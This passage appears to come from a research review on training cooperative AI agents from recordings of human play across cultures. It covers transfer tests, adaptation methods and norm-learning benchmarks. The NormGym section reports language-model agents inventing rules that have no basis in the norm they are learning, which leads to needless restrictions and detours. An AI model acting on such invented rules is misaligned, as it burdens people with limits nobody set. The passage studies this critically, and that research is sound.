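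Baumard and Sperber propose giving different populations the same detailed story, including where the money came from and how the players are related, then checking whether people use those facts in the same way. If they do, a clone trained with such descriptions might work in a new population if given the right description of the local situation. The Maasai result does not show that framing explains most differences between societies. In the sixteen cities, students played the same game on a computer with the same rules, so framing could explain the differences there only if the students' backgrounds led them to interpret the game differently.

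### From games to ordinary life

People who share onions or tokens in a game may not share as readily outside it. *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?* (Levitt and List, 2007) argues that laboratory games probably exaggerate people's concern for others. Participants volunteer and know that a researcher is watching, the choice often has an obvious moral side, and the stakes are usually small. The paper's main example is a set of experiments with sports-card dealers. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more money. Dealers who were unlikely to meet the buyer again did this much less in the market, where they didn't know they were being studied.

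Like those laboratory dealers, all recorded players are being watched to some degree. A clone learns how people act when a computer logs every move, but a household robot would work with people who may have stopped noticing the robot.

Camerer, in *The Promise and Success of Lab-Field Generalizability in Experimental Economics*, replied that most experiments are meant to find general principles rather than to copy one market. He argued that a fair test compares a laboratory game with a field setting that closely resembles it, and that such comparisons mostly show good agreement. He also reanalysed the card dealers' data and judged the evidence of a difference weaker than Levitt and List had suggested.

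In *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019) had participants play several standard games, then presented them with requests for help or donations outside the laboratory and asked about their past behaviour. The games predicted very little of participants' responses to the requests or their reported past behaviour. The correlation of 0.29 that Falk and colleagues found among the Zurich students is similarly weak and accounts for only about 8% of the variation.

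Part of the weakness comes from noise. A single decision is a poor measure of anyone's generosity, whether it is a game or a request to donate. If $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the reliabilities of the two measures (the share of variation that reflects stable differences between people), then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{k_1 k_2}.$$

If the measures of behavior in the game and outside it each had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 between the two behaviors would appear as 0.3. Recording many rounds per person would reduce the noise in the game measure, but a researcher would also need to observe many of each person's decisions outside the game.

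With correlations this low, an agent can learn very little from a few minutes of play about how generous a particular customer is. But someone designing a rule for a group mainly needs to know whether people cooperate more under one rule than another, and that comparison could hold outside the laboratory even if individuals' scores don't. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues found that a society's play often resembled its everyday life, though they usually made these comparisons after seeing the results. The dispute can't be settled for all games at once, because people's responses to a rule in the laboratory may carry over to some settings and not others.

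### Centaur and other language models

Most clones work in a single game. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained one model, Centaur, on many tasks. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, with more than 60,000 participants and over 10 million choices, and trained Meta's existing language model Llama 3.1 to predict each choice. This is behavioural cloning with text in place of a game state.

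Centaur predicted the choices of people it hadn't trained on better than the original Llama did, and in nearly all the experiments it also beat models that psychologists had designed for the specific task. The team then changed the tasks. One test replaced a story about spaceships with one about travelling by magic carpet. In another, participants chose among three options instead of the two in the training data for that kind of task. A third used logical reasoning problems, a kind of task absent from the training data. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the original Llama in all three tests.

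The tests of Centaur are the best evidence so far that a model of human choices can carry over to new tasks. They are weaker evidence about cooperation, because the training data came mostly from experiments on individual learning and decision-making. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were disproportionately WEIRD. The tests changed the task without systematically changing the population, so they don't show how well Centaur would predict the choices of players in Athens or among the Hadza.

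Critics doubt that Centaur works the way people do. In a short-term memory test by Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), it recalled as many as 256 digits, while people usually recall about seven. Liu and Ding, in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced a task's instructions with an instruction to always give a particular answer. On some tasks, Centaur still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions. It had apparently learned regularities in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one.

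A model can predict play well within the original experiments without using the instructions players were given, but it often needs them to predict play in other populations and settings. A model that makes little use of the instructions would predict the same play in an *osotua* game as in a plain trust game, and Cronk's results show that this would be wrong.

Another approach uses written descriptions of a society instead of recordings of its members. For *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (2025), González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja collected web pages about six small-scale societies, had a language model summarise each society's culture, and instructed GPT-3.5 to play as a member of each. The simulated Machiguenga and Tsimane were more selfish than the simulated Aché, as in the human games. The researchers claim only a qualitative resemblance and recommend the method for trying out experiments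 before fieldwork.

That modest claim seems right. The ultimatum results from these societies have been public for two decades, so the model may have seen them in training, or the web search may have found them. Each simulated society is also a single profile run 100 times, which shows little about how its members differ. And when Zhou and colleagues compared five models' answers to the World Values Survey with people's, GPT-3.5 came closest to the answers from WEIRD countries. The simulated Yanomami are more interesting because González Bonorino's team knew of no human results for them in these games. The model therefore had no known results to copy, and fieldwork could test its predictions.

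### How to test transfer

A convincing test needs recordings from at least two populations, which can be called A and B. Both should play the same game under carefully translated instructions, for stakes worth about the same locally. The researcher holds back some people from each population for testing and trains one model on the rest of A and another on the rest of B, with equal amounts of data. Each model then predicts the held-out players from both populations. This gives four errors. For example, if the error is the average cross-entropy per decision:

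| | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| Trained on B | 1.05 | 1.20 |

(The numbers are invented.) A researcher who had only the first row might conclude that A's model transfers badly, since its error rises by 0.40. But B's players are harder to predict even for a model trained on them, and this accounts for 0.30 of the rise. The cost of using the wrong model is the difference within a column, or

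$$E_{AB} - E_{BB} = 0.10$$

for population B, where $E_{AB}$ is the error of the model trained on A and tested on B. For population A, the cost is $1.05 - 0.90 = 0.15$. If both models had learned their own populations perfectly, the cost for B would equal the average KL divergence between how B's players and A's players act in the situations that B's players reach. It would be zero only if they acted alike in those situations.

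With real data, some of the difference would come from which people were randomly assigned to each training set. The researcher should repeat the procedure with different random splits, keeping all of one person's games on the same side of each split. If people play in fixed groups, the researcher must keep each group together.

A model can predict most actions correctly and still miss rare ones that matter a great deal, so the models should also play complete games. With the sixteen-city game, the researcher could check whether clones from each city reproduce the effect that allowing punishment had in that city. If the aim is a cooperative agent, the researcher could train one agent with A's clone and another with B's, then have people from both populations play with both agents.

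A first version could use Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter's public dataset, without recruiting new players. Its 16 cities would give 256 combinations of training and test city, 240 of them with two different cities. Each city has only about 70 students, in 17 or 18 groups, so a large neural network would probably memorise them. A model with a few parameters, like McKee and colleagues' simulated players, would be a better start.

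For a new study, the number of people depends on how large a difference the researcher hopes to detect. The gap between Oliveira and colleagues' two groups (0.24 against 0.14 onions per soup) is about $d = 0.10/0.25 = 0.4$ standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} = \frac{15.7}{0.16} \approx 98$$

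people. A difference half as large would take four times as many, or about 390 per group. Planning for the smaller figure is sensible, because published differences tend to shrink when somebody repeats the study.

This calculation assumes that people play independently, as they did with Oliveira and colleagues' scripted bot. Members of a group influence each other, so they provide less information than the same number of separate players. If each group has $m$ members and $\rho$ is the correlation between members of the same group, the required number of people grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. For groups of four with a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.9, which raises the requirement from 98 people to about 186.

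The estimate of about 100 people per group also applies only to comparing average giving. Detecting a difference between two models' errors may take more or fewer people, depending on how much those errors vary from person to person, which a small pilot study could measure. Training the models requires additional people.

The same design can test whether the models transfer to another task. Everyone from A and B would play a second game, such as Oliveira and colleagues' donation game, and the researcher would keep those recordings out of training. If each population's model also predicts that population's players better than the other model does in the second game, then the models have learned something about each population that isn't specific to the kitchen game.

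## Choosing whose behaviour to copy and adapting to a new group

A restaurant that wants a robot for its own kitchen needs it to work with perhaps twelve cooks. It can record all of them, and training on a thousand games played by strangers might teach the robot habits that nobody in that kitchen has. The recordings will go out of date as staff leave, so recording the current staff again matters more than enlarging the dataset.

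A government that wants to test a tax rule on clones has a harder task. It must copy people in the right proportions, including those who would never answer an advertisement for an online game, because the tax would apply to them too. It also needs the full range of behaviour, since a few free riders can ruin a rule that works well with average players.

A general assistant has no single target population because it has to fit in with each household or office it works in. If a group makes up 1% of users, a proportional sample of 1,000 people contains about ten of its members. Recruiting 50 people from each of 20 groups costs about the same and gives the model more data on the small groups. The researcher can still reweight the data to estimate overall averages.

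### Why a blend can suit nobody

Suppose people in one building walk half a metre to the left of the corridor's centre line when they pass each other, and people in another building walk half a metre to the right. A robot and a person need 70 cm between their centres to pass. A designer trains the robot to predict where people in both buildings walk, using squared error, so it learns the average position.

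With equal data from both buildings, the robot walks down the middle, only 50 cm from the path of anyone coming the other way, and collides with people in both buildings. If 80% of the data come from the first building, the robot keeps 30 cm to the left. It then passes people there with 10 cm to spare but collides with everyone in the second building. Balancing the data therefore makes the robot worse in the first building without making it usable in the second.

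A clone that predicts probabilities instead of an average position would pick a side at random and collide half the time in each building. Lerer and Peysakhovich call two conventions incompatible if the players are no longer in equilibrium when one follows the first and the others follow the second. They point out that training an agent with a mixture of partners makes it more robust but doesn't solve this problem, so the robot still has to find out which building it is in.

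### Four remedies

| Remedy | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting to quotas | Screening many people to find members of small groups | The model still blends incompatible conventions |
| One model per group | Enough recordings from every group | Someone has to assign each user to a group |
| Inferring the partner's style during play | A varied set of training partners, and some poor early moves | The partner's style is missing from the set |
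| Fine-tuning on local data | Recording the new group, then retraining | Too little data to change the model's habits |

Quotas for small groups are expensive to fill. If a group makes up 2% of a crowdwork site, a researcher has to screen about 5,000 people to find 100 members. Oliveira and colleagues recruited 203 of their 300 participants through Prolific because its filters let them screen people more precisely. But a quota balances only the traits it specifies. Their White and Latino samples had nearly the same average age, yet 41% of the White participants placed themselves in the political centre, compared with 21% of the Latino participants.

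Training a separate model for each group avoids blending the groups' behaviour, but leaves less data for each model. Splitting 300 people by two ethnic groups, two genders and three age bands leaves an average of 25 people per model. An alternative is to share most of the model between people. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (2025) describes a chess model trained on the games of 47,864 players, with a short list of numbers for each player's style. To add a new player, the program keeps the rest of the model fixed and fits only that player's numbers, which takes few games. This works if the new player's style is roughly a mixture of adjustments that the model learned from earlier players.

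An agent can also work out a partner's style while they play. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) starts with a generative model of artificial partners and sorts their styles into clusters. The agent learns how to respond to each cluster, then compares each cluster's predictions with what its partner actually does. A simple version of the updating rule is

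$$w_i \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\frac{w_i\,p_i(a)}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j(a)} + \frac{\alpha}{N},$$

where $w_i$ is the agent's belief that the partner has style $i$, $p_i(a)$ is the probability that this style gave to the partner's latest action $a$, and $N$ is the number of styles. The last term keeps every style slightly plausible, so the agent can notice if the partner changes.

Suppose there are two styles, A and B, and each move is nine times as likely under one as under the other. With $\alpha = 0.02$, the agent's belief in B settles at about 1% after a long run of A moves. If the partner switches to B, that belief rises to about 50% after two moves and 89% after three. With $\alpha = 0$, the agent would need 20 B moves to cancel out 20 A moves.

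In a version of Overcooked with two recipes and order timers, this agent did better with new partners, including people in an online study, than the agents it was compared with. The researchers limit their claim to partners whose strategies resemble those in training, and all the training partners were artificial. If people in a workplace follow a convention that none of the clusters contains, the agent will settle on whichever wrong style best predicts their behaviour.

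*CooT* (2025) describes an agent that takes earlier rounds with a partner as input and adapts without retraining. In a study in the ring-shaped kitchen, 36 people played eight rounds in a row with each agent, and many remarked that the CooT agent coordinated better as the rounds went on. The people were also getting used to the agent, which may explain part of the improvement.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself and can take a lot of data. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) reports that an earlier method for copying individual chess players needed about 5,000 games per player before it was more accurate than a model of players in general. With only a few games, fine-tuning the general model raised its accuracy by 0.5 percentage points. A newer method, Maia4All, first learns from a set of prototype players with many games each, then matches a new player to these prototypes and fine-tunes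 from there. According to *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), it can do this with as few as 20 games from the new player. That paper also criticises the usual measure of success, move accuracy, because it ignores how much a person's choices naturally vary. Chess is competitive, so these figures are only a rough guide to cooperative games.

In a coordination game, a little local data can be enough if the agent can work out the rest by self-play. Lerer and Peysakhovich train each player to maximise

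$$J_i(\pi) + \lambda \sum_{(s,a)\in D_i} \ln \pi_i(a \mid s),$$

where $J_i$ is the player's expected reward in self-play, $D_i$ is a small set of observed situations and actions from the local group, and $\lambda$ sets how much those observations count. Self-play teaches the agent to drive without crashing, and the observations steer it towards the local side of the road. In three games, this made the agent much more likely to learn the group's convention, even with too little data for cloning to work. In one of them, it found a convention that self-play alone very rarely reached.

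The observations have to guide training without overriding it. Lerer and Peysakhovich give the example of five players who each choose A or B and score a point for every other player who makes the same choice. Normally all five end up choosing the same letter. If the program forces one of them to choose A because someone was once observed choosing it, the other four can settle on B, and that player scores nothing. The researchers therefore suggest reducing $\lambda$ during training. The method also assumes that the group has one stable convention. In a workplace where the day and night shifts do things differently, the observations would give the agent conflicting examples.

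### Simulated people for missing groups

Some groups are hard to recruit, and language models seem to offer a cheap substitute. For example, González Bonorino and colleagues built "synthetic cultural agents" from web pages about six small-scale societies. Each agent had to accept or refuse eleven possible offers of a share of a day's wage, ranging from none of it to all of it. As a proposer, the simulated Yanomami player was more selfish than the others, but as a responder it often refused low offers.

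Such an agent depends on what people who write web pages, who are often outsiders, consider distinctive about a society. The researchers say their agents should complement human participants rather than replace them.

Newer models still lean towards Western answers. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) compared how language models and people in ten countries answered the World Values Survey, in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*. When they asked a model to answer as a typical human, its answers resembled those from Catholic Europe. Asking it to answer as someone from a particular country moved its answers only part of the way towards that country's. The simulated answers also varied much less than real people's.

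Abels and colleagues reduced the first problem by building each persona from a real respondent's answers to questions about values. To simulate Moldova, they sampled Moldovan respondents, described their values in words, and had the model answer other questions as those people. This reduced the error for most combinations of model and country, and the improvements were largest for countries such as Ghana that the models had represented badly.

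To make the answers more varied, they flattened the model's probabilities. If $p_k$ is the probability of answer $k$, which has the numerical value $r_k$, the adjusted probability is

$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T}\,e^{\beta r_k}.$$

A value of $T$ above 1 spreads the answers out but also tends to pull their average towards the middle of the scale, so the program chooses $\beta$ to restore the average. For example, suppose a model gives the answers 1 to 5 probabilities of 1%, 4%, 15%, 70% and 10%, for an average of 3.84. Flattening with $T = 2$ lowers the average to 3.58. The second factor restores it to 3.84 and leaves the variance at 0.91, nearly twice the original 0.47.

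Both corrections require real survey data, so neither works for a group that nobody has surveyed. Abels and colleagues add that better averages don't imply accurate predictions for individuals, and that they haven't tested the method on behaviour. If simulated players are too alike, an agent that trains with them will rarely meet an unusual partner, and a rule tested on them may look safe because too few of them free ride. So simulated people are a poor replacement for missing players in training data, at least until somebody has compared how they play with how the group plays.

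Simulated participants may be more useful for checking the experiment before people play. *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) has 50 of them reason through a draft study and looks for questions that they interpret differently. Their answers don't have to be realistic, because a question with several possible readings is faulty even if only a simulation reveals them. In the paper's comparison, this method produced more new and useful criticisms than a pilot study with people. A researcher who plans to use the same game in two countries could use it to check whether the instructions make a transfer sound like a gift or a loan. Simulated participants may still miss a local meaning, so the researcher also needs readers from each country.

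### Learning a norm by watching

An agent would need much less preparation if it could join a group and pick up the norms as a new employee does. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *NormGym* by placing language-model agents in simulated cafés, libraries and other public places. Each place has one hidden norm, such as "nobody may leave through the left door", "move only on even-numbered turns" or "queue in a zigzag". The 50 norms are arbitrary so that the agents can't recall them from their training.

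The newcomer has tasks such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The other characters follow scripts, and at least one of them sometimes breaks the norm. Anyone who breaks it gets a red X that everyone can see for one turn. The newcomer gains 10 points for each completed goal and loses 20 for each violation. After 200 steps, the researchers hold the newcomer's stated belief about the norm fixed and test the newcomer in new situations where the shortest route would break the norm. It succeeds only if it finishes the task without a violation.

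| Newcomer | Success in the familiar place | Success in a new place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88% | 88% |

The agents mainly struggled to work out the norm, since GPT-5.6 Sol usually followed it when told what it was. For the human figure, Li and colleagues report the best result rather than an average, because they wanted to check that the tasks were possible, not to measure typical human ability. Fifty people each tried two of 25 norms, so about four people tried each norm.

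The models learned most from their own violations, less from seeing others penalised, and hardly anything from seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol mistakenly believed that agents had to stay away from members of other groups. It saw others break this supposed rule 173 times without a penalty, but gave it up only after being penalised itself. People said they relied mainly on watching others, or on both watching others and their own mistakes.

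The set-up may explain part of this difference. The model's own penalties were described in words in the prompt and included in the record of its last ten steps, while other characters' penalties appeared as marks in the picture. Giving the model a written log of everyone's moves and penalties would show whether it can't learn from others or just had trouble keeping track of them.

Li and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant habits would mislead the models. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had handled perfectly and gave all the other characters an extra habit, such as pausing after every step, with no penalty for ignoring it. The model still succeeded every time on six norms but did worse on the two that banned a particular door. In one of those, it interpreted the pauses as queueing and giving way. Because the model had already mastered all eight norms, the test probably understates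 how much such habits would interfere with harder ones.

Even without added habits, the models invented rules. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final beliefs, 43% had no basis in the norm and another 29% only repeated the task instructions. These percentages are approximate because GPT-5.6 Sol sorted the rules, including its own, into these categories. In one case, Claude Opus 5 correctly described how to queue but added restrictions on where to walk and how to leave. An agent with such beliefs might never break a real norm but still take pointless detours.

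Training helped a little. A small model that never succeeded at first reached a 13.7% success rate on unfamiliar norms after practising both making its own moves and judging other people's. It still learned almost nothing from watching others.

Real groups would be harder to adapt to in some ways, because disapproval is often delayed or private and norms change, but easier in others, because many real norms have a purpose that an agent could guess. For now, it seems safer to ask staff to write down the norms they can state than to let a care robot discover them by breaking them, since residents would suffer from its mistakes.

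### Should an agent copy a group's norms?

Oliveira and colleagues argue that AI systems should learn values from the community they work in, much as a child does. Cultures disagree about what is acceptable, so any universal code would impose some people's values on others. Training a model on text from across the internet doesn't avoid this, because everyone gets the same mixture of values. Their case is hard to dispute for conventions, such as which side of a corridor to walk on, because following the local convention harms nobody. Norms are more difficult because a group can have bad ones.

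Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that an agent learning from a prejudiced group may learn its prejudices. They reply that designers can filter what the agent learns from and what it does, to block behaviour that is discriminatory or breaks the society's laws or principles. But somebody has to choose the filter, and if it depends on local law, it will let through any discrimination that the law allows. A defender of attuned AI could accept a few fixed limits, such as basic human rights, and let agents adapt within them. This gives up some of the original argument against a universal code, but a short list of prohibitions imposes much less than a complete set of values.

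Zhou and colleagues provide some evidence for the worry. They had language models judge whether five models' survey answers violated human rights. Models whose answers were less WEIRD were 2% to 4% more likely to give an answer judged to violate them, such as agreeing that a husband should always know where his wife is. The researchers used Asian, Arab and African human rights charters as well as a global declaration. However, the five models are old and differ in many ways besides culture. The automatic judgements were also correct in only 91% of the cases that people checked, and that error rate could hide or exaggerate a small difference.

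An agent might also mistake a group's average for a person's values. In the onion-sharing game, if giving followed a bell curve in each group, a randomly chosen Latino participant would have given more than a randomly chosen White participant about 61% of the time. Guessing by ethnicity which of the two gave more would be only slightly better than tossing a coin. According to San Diego State University's *A new way to teach AI cultural values* (2026), the researchers want attuned AI to recognise context and remain flexible instead of categorising individuals. An agent could do this by starting with the group's average and adjusting its estimate as it observes the person. It would still have to decide at the start which group the person belonged to, and some people would object to that even if the agent corrected itself within minutes. Learning the conventions of a place avoids much of the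 problem, because a robot can treat everyone in a building alike.

People also do things they don't approve of. Many drivers who exceed the speed limit would not want a self-driving car to learn from them. Oliveira and colleagues recorded behaviour without measuring participants' beliefs or intentions towards the other cook, so some people who kept their onions may have thought they ought to share. Behaviour is still useful evidence, because people often describe themselves as more generous than they are, and their actions show what they will give up for others. Penalties don't reliably show what a group approves of. In some of the sixteen cities where students played the punishment game, they punished generous players about as harshly as free riders. Researchers can learn more about what a group approves of by asking players after the game what someone in their position should do and what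 they think the others would say.

An agent that copies a culture well can still do harm. Oliveira and colleagues warn that someone could use one to win many people's trust at once by imitating their cultural identities. They call for research on when such mimicry helps or harms people.

### What a report should state

To judge a claim about a trained agent, a reader needs to know who played, who was excluded, which people the researchers say the claim applies to, and which people they tested it on. The table gives these facts for the agents that learned from the onion-sharing game.

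| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who played? | 300 US adults from Prolific, Positly and Mechanical Turk, recruited from November 2021 to September 2022; 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino; median age 28; 68% women |
| Who was excluded? | Minors, and anyone who could not show in the tutorial that they had learned to move, carry ingredients and deliver a soup |
| For whom is the claim? | The two groups' average behaviour in this game, with a proposed extension to other tasks and cultures |
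| On whom was it tested? | No new people; the researchers compared the agents with one another in six more kitchens and a donation game |

These answers support the claim that the method captured a difference in sharing between two groups of US crowdworkers in one kitchen. To claim that an agent has learned Latino or White Americans' values, the researchers would need to recruit players from outside the crowdwork sites, use several kinds of game, and run the missing test with people.
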